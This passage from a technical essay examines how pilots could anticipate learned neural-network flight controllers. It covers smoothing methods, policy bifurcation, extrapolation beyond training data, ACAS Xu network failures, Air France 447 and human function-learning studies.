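The calculation makes the slope look easier to anticipate than it is, because it assumes that the pilot knows the slope as well as the threshold. An instructor can teach "60 tonnes", and a display can show whether the aircraft is above or below it, but a network's response to four inputs can't be stated in a sentence. The calculation also underestimates how hard the threshold is to anticipate, because it assumes that the pilot knows a threshold exists. Crews who fell into the altitude-capture trap didn't know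 that the altitude where capture began mattered.

### Why trained policies are often rough

Many control networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit passes on its input if the input is positive, in which case the unit is "on", and otherwise outputs zero. While the same units stay on, the network computes the command *a* from the state *s* with one linear formula, *a* = *W*ᵣ*s* + *b*ᵣ, where *r* labels the region of states that share this on-off pattern. When a unit turns on or off, the network switches to a different formula. The two formulas agree at the boundary, so the command doesn't jump there, but its slope changes.

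Such a region is close to a mode because the controller follows one fixed rule inside it, but it has no name and no designer chose its boundaries. For *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues trained networks of 18 sizes, with 32 to 192 units, to control simulated walking, running and swimming robots, and counted the region boundaries the robots crossed as they moved. The density of regions along the finished policy's path rose by only about 50 percent during training, even though finer regions in frequently visited states might allow finer control. The density depended mainly on the number of units, and paths made of random actions had a similar density.

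No pilot could learn so many regions one by one. Whether that matters depends on how much the formulas differ between neighbouring regions, which the number of regions doesn't measure. For example, a network with a thousand tiny changes of slope may be easier to follow than one with a single sharp bend.

A learned policy's response is often steep because of the goal that engineers set in training. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, investigated why policies that could choose any command in a range so often chose the extremes. Let the command *a* run from −1 to 1, and suppose that it affects the motion in proportion to its size and that using it carries no penalty. Its contribution to the goal is then *c* × *a*, where *c* depends on the situation. This is a straight line, so the best command is 1 when *c* is positive and −1 when *c* is negative,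 and it reverses suddenly when *c* changes sign. A level-off policy trained only to reach 10,000 feet as fast as possible would tend toward full nose-up followed by full nose-down.

Seyde and colleagues tested the idea by modifying several learning systems so that they could output only the two extreme values. On most of the simulated tasks, the restricted policies did about as well as the originals. The originals also concentrated their commands near the limits, even though they could use the whole range.

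A penalty on large commands can make the command change gradually with the situation. If the penalty is *a*², the policy maximises *ca* − *a*², which peaks at *a* = *c*/2 as long as that is within the limits. In one task with such a penalty, the policy had to balance a pole on a moving cart. It swung the pole up with extreme commands and then held it there with commands near zero. But the penalty can discourage a policy from exploring during training, so it may never find a good solution.

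Newer training runs still produce rough policies. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to control a robot arm in simulation, using a standard learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). In every simulated trial, the policy brought the arm within 10 centimetres of its target and kept it there for a second. The real arm kept oscillating, so the policy succeeded in only 8.3 percent of trials. The experiment shows that sensitivity remains a practical problem, though it didn't test whether the commands went to the extremes.

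They separate two causes of a fluctuating command:

rate of change of command ≤ |*J* × *ds*/*dt*| + |*J*| × |*dε*/*dt*|

*J* is the policy's local sensitivity to each input, *ds*/*dt* is the real motion, and *dε*/*dt* is the rate of change in sensor noise. If the policy changes its command by 5 feet per minute for each foot of altitude, a 4-foot flicker from altimeter noise changes the command by 20 feet per minute, which a pilot watching a steady climb could not foresee.

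### Training a policy to respond gently

Most smoothing methods add a penalty during training and leave the network's structure unchanged. CAPS (2021) penalises differences between commands at successive moments, and between the command for the real state and the command for a randomly disturbed copy of it. L2C2 (2022) sets the size of the disturbance by how far the system moves in one step, which lets the policy vary more freely beyond that distance.

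Kwak and Hwang's method, ASAP, is the most relevant to anticipation. An extra output of the network learns to predict the next command from the preceding state, and training penalises the policy when its command differs from the prediction. A second penalty discourages sudden changes in how fast the command changes. However, the prediction covers only one time step, which is far too short for a pilot to act on.

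LipsNet, from 2023, instead builds the limit on sensitivity into the network. The network calculates its own sensitivity as it runs and rescales its output accordingly, which takes extra computing time. A later version, LipsNet++, adds a noise filter and applies the limit during training instead.

Researchers usually compare these methods with a smoothness score that gives more weight to high frequencies in the commands, so a lower score means smoother commands. ASAP reduced the score by an average of 43.3 percent with PPO and 27.9 percent with SAC (soft actor-critic), another common algorithm. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it cut the PPO score by 89.5 percent, but the total reward, which measures how well the robot did the task, fell by about 7 percent. Kwak and Hwang suspect that the penalty was too strong in situations that called for quick changes of action.

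In their method, CATS, Ahn and colleagues penalise only the difference between successive commands and raise the penalty steadily during training, so that the policy learns the task before it learns to be smooth. CATS reduced the score by 63.2 percent on average over five tasks and two algorithms, and the average return was at least as high as without smoothing in every case. Their PPO results for Hopper show how much the methods differ.

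| Method | Return (higher is better) | Smoothness score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 2,658 | 1.162 |
| CAPS | 2,440 | 0.471 |
| L2C2 | 2,704 | 1.502 |
| ASAP | 2,780 | 0.441 |
| LipsNet++ | 1,878 | 0.543 |
| CATS | 3,002 | 0.222 |

Each return in the table is uncertain by roughly 500 to 700 points either way, which is too much to rank the methods by performance. The differences in smoothness are much clearer. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ for this comparison but used existing settings for the other three methods, which may have helped CATS.

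Smoothing can still reduce performance. LipsNet++ with PPO worsened the return from −218 to −671 on a task of swinging up and balancing a pendulum. When Ahn and colleagues increased the smoothing on Hopper and on a simulated two-legged walker, penalizing only changes between successive commands preserved much more performance than penalizing sensitivity in every direction. A policy needs to respond sharply to some changes, and a penalty that covers all changes can remove those responses.

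In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) found that the original L2C2 barely smoothed the policy, and they redesigned it. Stronger settings of the new version made a simulated four-legged robot move more smoothly but more slowly. In ten trials on a real four-legged robot, though, the smoothed policy used less energy and followed speed commands about as accurately as the unsmoothed one. When the researchers removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed, the robot fell over with the unsmoothed policy but stayed upright with the smoothed one.

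One of the faults they identified in the original method also matters for an observer. The method averaged the penalty over many situations, so a few very steep places could remain among many gentle ones. Their version gives the worst cases more weight, but it still doesn't guarantee a value of *K*. A low smoothness score doesn't guarantee one either, because it describes commands along the paths the robot took. A pilot who relied on that score would know that the policy usually responds gently, but not where it responds sharply.

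### When the middle action is the wrong one

In a level-off, a climb rate between two acceptable ones is usually acceptable too. But when steering around an obstacle, left and right may both be safe while straight ahead is not.

Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that for some tasks of this kind, no continuous policy is safe from every starting point. If vehicles start at every point on a closed loop around the obstacle and all head for the same small goal area beyond it, a continuous policy can stretch and bend the loop they form, but it can't break it. The loop therefore can't shrink into the goal area without some part of it crossing the obstacle.

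If the starting points don't surround the obstacle, a continuous policy may be able to avoid it by always passing on the same side. Vehicles that start on the other side then take a long detour. To let each vehicle take the shorter route, the policy has to switch abruptly from left to right.

In simulation, Zou and colleagues started a vehicle directly in line with an obstacle and one centimetre to either side. Near the middle, a conventional continuous policy blended steering left with steering right and broke the safety limits. Their own network proposes several weighted actions and takes the one with the highest weight, so its steering can change abruptly. It passed the obstacle safely. A wheeled robot driving at 0.3 metres per second gave the same result. Under the continuous policy, it avoided the obstacle when it started to either side but hit it when it started in the centre. The unsafe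 starting positions in the simulation spanned less than a centimetre, so tests from random positions had made the continuous policy look safe.

A policy that jumps between actions can fail because of small measurement errors. de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, simulated a vehicle that steered left on one side of a dividing line and right on the other. Near the line, small errors shifted its measured position from one side to the other, so it kept switching between left and right and drove into an obstacle.

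They fixed this by training two policies for two overlapping areas. The vehicle keeps its current policy until it leaves that policy's area. This works, but it reintroduces a hidden variable, as the margin in a run-time monitor does. In the overlap, the vehicle's direction depends on which policy it was already following, so the display needs to show which policy is active.

Lamport (1984) argues more broadly, in *Buridan's Principle*, that no continuous physical mechanism can always turn a continuously varying input into one of two separate choices before a fixed deadline. He named the principle after the imaginary donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay. Let *x* be the donkey's starting position between bales at 0 and 1. If it starts at either bale, it stays there. If its position after a given time is a continuous function of *x*, some starting positions must leave it between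 the bales, however long that time is.

An aircraft faces this problem even though it can climb or dive. Lamport considers one flying toward a stationary balloon. He assumes that it can't stop and that if it starts far enough to the left, right, above or below, it passes the balloon on that side. A large rectangle of starting positions then produces a ring of paths around the balloon. As the rectangle shrinks to a point, the ring must also shrink to a point, crossing the balloon on the way, so some starting positions lead to a collision. Unlike the aircraft, a car approaching a tree can escape by stopping while its driver decides.

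Taken literally, the principle also applies to the jumping policy, since a physical computer has to compare two weights that may be almost equal. In practice this need not matter. Computer designers had the same problem with circuits that decide whether a signal has arrived, and they solved it by allowing a little more time. The chance that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with the time allowed, so engineers can make it much smaller than the chance of other failures. Lamport's principle rules out a guaranteed decision by a deadline, but it doesn't show that indecision will be common, and Lamport says nobody knows how often it causes accidents among human drivers.

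This doesn't count against learned policies in particular, because mode-based logic also turns continuous measurements into yes-or-no decisions, and its switching conditions have the same critical points. For example, either controller must choose between landing and going around, because an aircraft that does half of each uses up the runway without landing. Near the threshold for a decision, a pilot can't reliably predict either controller's choice from instruments too imprecise to show which side of the threshold the aircraft is on. A mode annunciator can at least show the choice once the controller has made it.

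### Small differences that grow

A smooth policy limits how much the next command can differ between two similar situations. Over half a minute, each command changes the situation, which changes the next command, and this feedback can shrink or enlarge a small difference.

The capture rule in the level-off shrinks small differences in altitude. The commanded climb rate per minute is five times the remaining altitude, so if the aircraft follows its commands exactly, the remaining altitude after *t* minutes is its starting value multiplied by *e*⁻⁵ᵗ. Two aircraft that begin 10 feet apart in height are less than a foot apart after 30 seconds. A pilot who misreads the altitude slightly will still predict the end of the manoeuvre well.

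Reversing the sign of the capture rule gives a policy for avoiding an obstacle at 10,000 feet. The aircraft climbs at 5 feet per minute for every foot it is above the obstacle, and descends at the same rate for every foot it is below. This policy is just as smooth as the capture rule, with *K* = 5 in both cases. But two aircraft that start 5 feet above and 5 feet below the obstacle are 122 feet apart after 30 seconds and still separating. An aircraft that starts exactly level with the obstacle flies into it, as expected from the arguments about continuous policies.

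In general, a difference *D* between two flights grows no faster than

*D*(*t*) ≤ *D*(0) × *e*ᴸᵗ

where *L* depends on the sensitivity of both the aircraft and the policy. If differences do grow at 5 per minute and the pilot knows the altitude to within 10 feet, the predicted path stays within 100 feet of the real one for about 28 seconds. Knowing the altitude to within one foot extends this only to 55 seconds. Better instruments help, but each tenfold improvement buys the same extra half-minute.

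Rough commands can also produce a predictable path. A large aircraft responds slowly, so a command that fluctuates rapidly around a steady average may hardly affect its flight. A smoothness score computed from the commands would penalize those fluctuations and could miss slow divergence, which would matter more to a pilot trying to predict the next half-minute.

### Training for a predictable path

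Engineers can also make the path itself part of the training goal. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, trained policies to maximise

expected reward − *k* × entropy rate

The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next state, given the states before it. The factor *k* sets how much reward the designer will give up for predictability. The entropy rate of a complicated system cannot be calculated directly, so a second network learns to predict the next state, and training penalizes the policy for entering situations where those predictions tend to be poor.

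The method was tested on a simulated car in highway traffic, with PPO as the starting point. At *k* = 1 the car became more predictable, as measured by its entropy rate, in large part because it drove about 10 percent slower and stopped overtaking. Episodes lasted 29.6 steps on average instead of 24.4, so total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9. Reward per step fell from about 0.77 to 0.71 because the task rewarded speed.

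At a roundabout, the same approach had the opposite effect on speed. The car drove through at a constant high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of complexity and leaving it quickly reduced the uncertainty. This behavior may be easy to predict statistically, but a human driver waiting to enter might not expect it.

That mismatch comes from the definition, which gives a frozen policy an entropy rate of zero in a simulator with no randomness, however intricate its path. A level-off policy could respond confusingly to altitude, speed and weight and still count as perfectly predictable in still air. The working method is somewhat stricter, since the second network also makes errors when the behaviour is too complicated for it to learn. But that network has seen a huge number of examples and receives every input exactly. To train a policy that pilots can predict in the same way,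 engineers would need a predictor that has the information pilots have and makes the mistakes they make.

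## What happens when the aircraft leaves the conditions the policy was trained on?

Each training example adjusts the network's parameters so that its command improves in that situation and in similar ones. In situations unlike any of the examples, training has not corrected the command, but the network still produces one just as quickly, with no outward sign that it may be wrong.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, demonstrate this with small ReLU networks that learned the curve *y* = *x*² from examples between −3 and 3. Such a network approximates the curve with a chain of straight pieces. When the number of examples rose from 5 to 150, the number of bends rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra examples mostly moved the bends to better places. Outside that range, no examples determine where a bend should go, so the last straight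 piece on each side continues in the same direction.

### An edge that no single instrument shows

An aircraft can leave the conditions the policy was trained on through a combination of inputs that are each normal individually. A pilot therefore can't recognise every such case by memorising a range for each input, such as weights from 50 to 70 tonnes.

Suppose engineers trained the level-off policy on flights at 50 to 70 tonnes and 230 to 290 knots. Heavier aircraft need more speed to stay up, so the airspeed in these flights was always within 10 knots of 230 + 3 × (*weight* − 50), with weight in tonnes. The flights cover only about 30 percent of the combinations of weight and speed within those ranges. An air traffic controller then slows a 68-tonne aircraft to 240 knots to keep it behind other traffic. The crew has often flown at that weight and at that speed, but the training flights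 at 68 tonnes included nothing slower than 274 knots.

Because weight and airspeed rose together in training, the policy may have learned either of two rules for when to start easing the climb. Under one rule, it starts easing 200 feet early at 50 tonnes, and 10 feet earlier for each extra tonne. Under the other, it starts 200 feet early at 230 knots, and 10 feet earlier for every extra 3 knots.

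| Aircraft | Climb eases, by the weight rule | Climb eases, by the airspeed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 68 tonnes, 284 knots (typical of training) | 380 feet early | 380 feet early |
| 68 tonnes, 274 knots (slowest in training) | 380 feet early | 347 feet early |
| 68 tonnes, 240 knots (not in training) | 380 feet early | 233 feet early |

The two rules never differ by more than about 33 feet in the training flights, so a network could learn either one or a mixture. The crew may expect the aircraft to level off early when it is heavy. If the network uses airspeed instead, the climb will start to ease 147 feet higher than they expect, which is about six seconds later at 1,500 feet per minute.

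Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that an idealised ReLU network can learn a straight-line rule well enough to apply it far outside its training data, provided the training examples spread out in every direction. When they held one input constant in training, or kept some inputs on one side of zero, the errors outside the data became much larger. They compare this to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

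Each extra input multiplies the number of combinations to cover. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally stored its decisions in lookup tables. Each table covers six quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two aircraft's speeds, with 10 to 41 levels for each quantity. That makes nearly 90 million situations per table (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*). A training set drawn from real flights would miss most of them.

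### Straight lines and constants

Networks don't behave randomly outside their data. Xu and colleagues found that the output of a ReLU network becomes almost perfectly straight along any line leading outward from the origin, often very close to the training data. Straight lines fitted to the outputs there always had an *R*² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers also proved that, for a direction *v* and a large enough distance *t*,

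π((*t* + *h*)*v*) − π(*tv*) ≈ β*h*

where *h* is a further step outward and β is a fixed slope that depends on the direction and on the training data. The proof covers an infinitely wide network with two layers, but experiments with networks of various depths and widths gave the same pattern.

A pilot may not expect the network to extrapolate in a straight line. The distance needed to level off grows with the square of the climb rate. At 0.05 g, it is 780 feet at 3,000 feet per minute and about 1,750 feet at 4,500. A network trained only up to 3,000 feet per minute that extrapolated in a straight line from there would allow about 1,550 feet at 4,500, so the aircraft would start to level off 200 feet late and have to pull about 12 percent harder. This would surprise a pilot who knows the physics, but might not surprise one who also extrapolates in a straight line. The error here is small enough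 to correct, but it grows as the climb rate rises.

Other kinds of network unit give different results. Rocha and colleagues found that the outputs of networks built from sigmoid units, which have upper and lower limits, levelled off outside the range of the training data. The outputs of networks built from GELU units, a smoother relative of the ReLU, usually kept growing in both directions. In one test, a GELU network that had learned *x*² between −3 and 3 gave about 1,100 at *x* = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000.

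Networks that take in images often drift toward a constant output instead. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The outputs tended to approach the best single answer the network could give without using the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the fixed terms in the network's formulas largely determined the output. Exceptions included images altered to fool the network.

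A researcher who knows the constant can predict this, but a pilot would also need to know when the drift begins. The constant could also be a bad command. If a camera-based level-off policy spent most of its training in a steady climb, its average command would be close to "keep climbing". Rocha and colleagues point out that a plausible constant may be more dangerous than an output that visibly runs away, because it arouses less suspicion.

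### Where the ACAS Xu networks go wrong

The ACAS Xu tables take up gigabytes, too much for typical avionics, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce them. The system chooses one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The networks are not a pure example of continuous control, since the advisories are discrete and the previous advisory helps determine which network runs next. But researchers can check them against a written specification, which most learned policies lack.

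Bak and Tran (2022) reported the best-known failures in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They worked backward from near-collisions, with the aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, to look for starting positions from which the networks would steer the aircraft there. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder flying straight, and they kept speeds and angles within the networks' training ranges. They usually found an unsafe case in under a minute.

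In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder, recorded as a number between −180 and 180 degrees, jumped from −180 to 180 even though the intruder had barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

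Random testing would probably have missed most of these cases. In encounters where the altitude difference stayed at zero, 1.5 million simulations averaged about 17 near-collisions. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million had none. An aircraft can therefore be within every declared range and still be in a state where the policy is unreliable.

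Boniol and colleagues found one reason in 2026, when they compared five of the networks with the original tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 percent of the states that required no manoeuvre, but on only 57 to 70 percent of those that required a turn. The no-manoeuvre states form large, uniform regions that are easy to learn, while the turns occupy narrow regions with complicated borders. Some disagreements may be minor, such as a weak turn in place of a strong one, but an observer who had watched the networks only in ordinary traffic would have learned little about how they behave when a turn is needed.

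One remedy is to store the network's mistakes. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) combined networks that were right on at least 97 percent of the table entries with a small table of the entries they got wrong. The system checks the small table first and uses the network only for situations not listed there, so its output is correct at every grid point. Between grid points, it would have to round to a grid point or rely on further proof. The researchers used simplified systems, and the full ones have up to 10,000 times as many states.

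Another approach is to prove specific properties of a network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still included ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, checked in 186 instances with a limit of about two minutes each. One of the original properties is that the system commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. If a property like this holds, a pilot can rely on it even though the network is otherwise unreadable. However, the property covers only a single output, and Bak and Tran's near-collisions came from sequences of outputs.

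### Changed surfaces and changed light

The limits of the training conditions are even harder to describe when a policy uses cameras, because flight data can't show that a runway or wall looks unfamiliar. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) describes a test of learned navigation among surfaces whose textures were not in the training data. Both conventional image networks succeeded in 0 percent of trials, with or without a LiDAR scanner, which measures distance by laser. The best network, based on a wiring map of a nervous system, improved from 44.2 to 58.4 percent with the scanner, but another dropped from 26.8 to 7.4 percent. LiDAR is unaffected by texture, so someone might reasonably have predicted that it would help every network.

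Lighting can change the kind of errors a vision network makes as well as how many. In tests of TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental network for keeping an aircraft on a taxiway's centreline, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) found markedly different misclassifications in bright and dark conditions. A crew that had learned to compensate for the errors in bright conditions could compensate the wrong way in the dark. *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (2026) still lists robustness to lighting and texture as an open research direction for landing drones by camera.

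A controller can sometimes handle conditions its network was not trained on by correcting for the network's errors in flight. *Neural-ESO* (2026) reports landing tests of a drone whose controller used a network to predict how air pushed down by the rotors would disturb it near the ground. Researchers then added a slope beside the landing zone that had not been there in training. With a conventional controller plus the network, the drone oscillated much more and settled less accurately. The paper's own controller also estimated the remaining disturbance from the drone's motion and corrected for it, and the drone landed successfully. Each configuration had only five trials. Placing a tighter limit on how much the network's output could change in response to small input changes improved the landings beside the slope but made the network less accurate in normal conditions.

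### Air France 447

Mode-based automation can be just as brittle outside the conditions it was designed for. On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives an example of how such a blockage affects an A330's readings. The airspeed reading drops from a correct 272 knots to 97. The altitude reading falls by about 300 feet, because the computer uses the speed to correct it, and a 30-knot headwind appears as a 249-knot tailwind. Readings of 97 knots on a runway and 34,700 feet in cruise are both normal, but no airliner flies that slowly at that altitude.

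A learned policy that used airspeed would have received an impossible combination of inputs and computed a command anyway. The A330's designers had written rules for such faults. The computers compare three airspeed measurements and drop one that differs too much from the others. If the remaining two disagree, or if the speed in use falls by more than 30 knots in a second, the aircraft switches from normal law to alternate law. These control laws are sets of rules that turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. After the switch, the computers no longer prevent a stall if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

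On flight 447, the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 and the aircraft changed to alternate law while the captain was resting. The pilot not flying said they had lost the speeds and mentioned alternate law, so at least one pilot had noticed the change. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA's simulation indicates that if the pilot flying had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have slowly rolled left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude.

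Other switching rules then made the aircraft harder to understand. The flight directors' steering cues disappeared when the measured speeds differed and came back whenever two of them matched. For about ten seconds, the flight directors were in a mode with a target climb of 6,000 feet per minute. The stall warning depended on the angle at which air met the wing, and the computers treated that measurement as invalid when all three speeds were below 60 knots. The rule was meant to prevent false alarms, but it silenced the warning while the aircraft was still stalled.

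The BEA also studied thirteen other cases of unreliable airspeed on Airbus A330s and A340s. In every case the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft stayed within its flight limits. The crews mostly kept the aircraft steady or descended. But four crews did not recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed, and the BEA found no sign that any crew applied the written procedure for it. In these cases, pilots survived an announced handover even when they didn't fully understand what had gone wrong.

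### An announced handover or a silent decline?

After an announcement, the crew knows to stop relying on their old expectations, and they can name the new state to each other and look up a procedure. They get no such signal when a policy gradually gets worse. They may attribute a late level-off to turbulence or their own mistake, and a controller that keeps correcting for a fault can mask it until it runs out of control authority.

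But an announced handover was hardly easier to foresee on the A330s. Crews in the thirteen cases reported no significant radar returns on their chosen path, and no one had requested the disconnection. An announcement also helps only if the pilots know what the new rules mean. Crews rarely encountered alternate law, and on flight 447 it came with a failed autopilot, changing steering cues and a list of fault messages.

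When a policy's performance declines gradually, pilots can have more time to respond. If the 68-tonne aircraft's policy uses the airspeed rule and the crew slows from 284 to 254 knots, the aircraft starts to reduce its climb as much as 100 feet later than they expect. At first the error is too small to notice or to matter much. An attentive crew might see a trend over several climbs and take over before reaching 240 knots. With a handover at a fixed threshold, the aircraft would behave normally until it reached the threshold, and the crew would then have to take over the whole task.

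This advantage depends on the decline being gradual. The ACAS Xu networks could change from one turn to the opposite one in a second, and a smooth policy whose output changes sharply outside its training data would not give much more notice. Pilots also can't observe a trend if they enter the unfamiliar region only once.

Mode-based logic can fail silently too. In two of the thirteen cases, the autothrottle stayed engaged and the flight directors remained on display while engine speed swung between 48 and 100 percent. In two others, the crew re-engaged an autopilot when two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. Comparing three probes works well if they fail separately, but ice can block them at the same time. The crew is told of a fault only if a monitor detects it, and engineers can add a monitor to either kind of controller.

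The announced handover is probably easier to deal with when the monitor recognises the failure and the crew has practised it. Its advantage is much smaller when the crew has half forgotten the rules the label refers to. These are inferences from accidents and worked examples, since none of the incidents involved a comparable learned controller.

### Wider training

Engineers can widen the range of conditions a policy handles by training it on more varied ones. In the level-off example, they could vary weight and airspeed independently in a simulator, so that the training data includes the missing pairings and the network can learn which of the two matters. This works as long as the engineers think of the right variables to vary.

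Recent drone-racing policies show that random variation in the training simulator can make a policy more robust, but too much reduces performance. In real flights for *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), drones performed better as researchers reduced the variation from 30 to 10 percent, but with no variation the drone no longer flew through the gates. *MonoRace* (2026) also set its level of variation to balance robustness against performance. The training ranges can be quite narrow. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied thrust by 10 percent either way and mass by only 5.

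Going beyond such a range does not always cause serious problems. The policies in *Crazyflow* (2026) were trained to follow a path with a drone whose characteristics did not vary. When the researchers added 11 grams, about a quarter of the drone's mass, the policies followed the path less accurately but kept the drone stable and still did better than a conventional controller. *Crazyflow* may have had a different result from *One Net to Rule Them All* because its simulator was more accurate or its task was easier. A crew can use the declared training range to see where the developers' evidence ends, but the controller's behaviour may not change until well beyond that point.

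### Detectors and their thresholds

If training will always leave some conditions uncovered, a monitor could at least report when the aircraft has entered them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes two common methods. One checks whether the inputs are within the conditions for which the system is approved. The other runs several separately trained networks and compares their outputs, on the assumption that the outputs will agree near the training data and differ away from it.

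A check that tests each input separately would pass the aircraft at 68 tonnes and 240 knots, unless its designers had also made it test the combination. Comparing a group of networks could also miss the problem, because if all of them learned the airspeed rule from the same flights, they would agree on the same late level-off. In a test on a rippling function, Rocha and colleagues found that groups of networks were confidently wrong about inputs far from the training data. Measures based on that distance did mark those inputs as uncertain. Rocha and colleagues count this as a fault, because a model that had found the exact rule could have answered correctly there. The warning would still be useful for a network that gets the answers wrong.

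A detector's alarms also have to be correct often enough for crews to trust them. Suppose one flight in 10,000 leaves the training distribution, and the detector catches 95 percent of those flights but also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of normal ones. In 10,000 flights, there would be about 100 false alarms and one correct one. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more real cases.

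Kang and colleagues suggest building the caution into the network instead. In their experiments, a network earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost 4 for a wrong one and scored 0 for declining to answer. Declining was therefore the best single response to give to every input, and the network tended to decline by itself as inputs became unfamiliar. This is harder to apply in a climb, because someone or something else has to fly if the network declines to give a command.

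The usual response is to hand control to the pilot or to a backup, as in run-time assurance. Suppose the level-off policy disconnects when its networks disagree by more than 60 feet about where to start easing the climb. Whether they disagree by that much depends irregularly on weight, airspeed and every other input, so no pilot could work out where the threshold lies. A gauge showing the disagreement would give the crew some warning of the handover. Without one, the handover is another automatic mode change whose condition the crew can't see.

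## How do people make sense of continuous behaviour that has no labels?

A pilot supervising a learned policy has to work out from experience how its commands depend on altitude, speed, weight and any other inputs. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this task since the 1960s and call it function learning. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly sees the value of one quantity, guesses the value of another that depends on it, and then sees the right answer. Most participants have been students, and none watched a flight controller, so the results are a better guide to which relationships people find hard than to how well a trained pilot would do.

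### Which relationships people learn easily

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, told 108 students that they would learn how the dose of an unknown substance affects a person's arousal. On each of 200 trials, a bar on the screen showed the dose, the student drew a second bar to predict the arousal, and a third bar showed the correct level. The relationship was a straight line for a third of the students, a curve that rose more and more slowly for another third, and one that rose and then fell for the rest.

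At first, the students did best with the straight line and worst with the hill. By the end, all three groups were wrong by only about 2.4 units on average, on a scale of 250. On new doses within the range they had practised, their average error was 3.2 units. This suggests that a pilot who has watched level-offs at 54 and 58 tonnes should predict one at 56 tonnes fairly well, provided the learned policy changes gradually between them.

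In *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*, Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments, many by the psychologist Berndt Brehmer, and found a fairly consistent order of difficulty. People learn a rising straight line fastest, then other rising curves, then falling ones, then curves that change direction. Waves that go up and down repeatedly are the hardest. In one experiment tabulated in *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015), the average error on a wave was nearly four times that on a straight line. Brehmer proposed that people try a straight line first and move on to more complicated curves only when it fails.

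The same review found that people learn a smooth relationship faster than an erratic pairing of the same inputs and outputs, which supports the case for smooth policies. But a smooth policy can still be hard to learn. Pilots should quickly learn a policy that eases the climb earlier in heavier aircraft, but they will probably take much longer to learn one that eases it early in light and heavy aircraft and late in those between.

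People who choose their own examples have the same difficulty. In *Sampling Heuristics for Active Function Learning*, Gelpi, Saxena and colleagues let 98 adults pick five points in time at which to see a drug's effect, then asked them to predict the effect at eight others. Across four imaginary drugs, participants again predicted best when the effect followed a straight line over time and worst when it followed a wave. Those who spread their five points evenly across the whole time range predicted better, but 15 people picked no points in the later half of the range for at least one drug.

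Airline pilots have even less choice about the weights they fly at, because those depend on the schedule and the passengers. An instructor could show them the extremes in a simulator. Busemeyer and colleagues also report that people learn hill-shaped and wave-shaped relationships better when the examples come in increasing order, which suggests stepping through the weights in order rather than mixing them.

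### Straight lines past the edge of experience

During training, DeLosh and colleagues used only doses from 30 to 70 on a scale of 0 to 100. They then tested the students on doses outside that range. The hill followed the formula

*arousal* = 210 − (*dose* − 50)² / 12

so arousal was about 177 at both edges of the practised range and would fall to about 2 at either end of the scale. Someone who continued in a straight line from the edge, keeping the slope there, would predict 77 at either end. The students who extrapolated in both directions gave average answers of 63 at the low extreme and 81 at the high one. They had learned the curve accurately where they had practised, but outside that range they bent it much too little.

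Of the 36 students who learned the hill, 29 extrapolated in both directions, five extrapolated only toward low doses, and two repeated answers they had learned in training. Their results within the practised range would not have revealed these differences, so an instructor who tested pilots only on ordinary flights could not tell which pilots would be badly wrong on an unusual flight.

More varied practice within the same range did not help either. Students who saw 50 different doses a few times each extrapolated about as well as students who saw eight doses many times each. In a second experiment, the researchers told 24 students only to learn each pair of values, without mentioning any relationship between them. These students extrapolated the hill in almost the same way, so a pilot may form a straight-line expectation without trying to.

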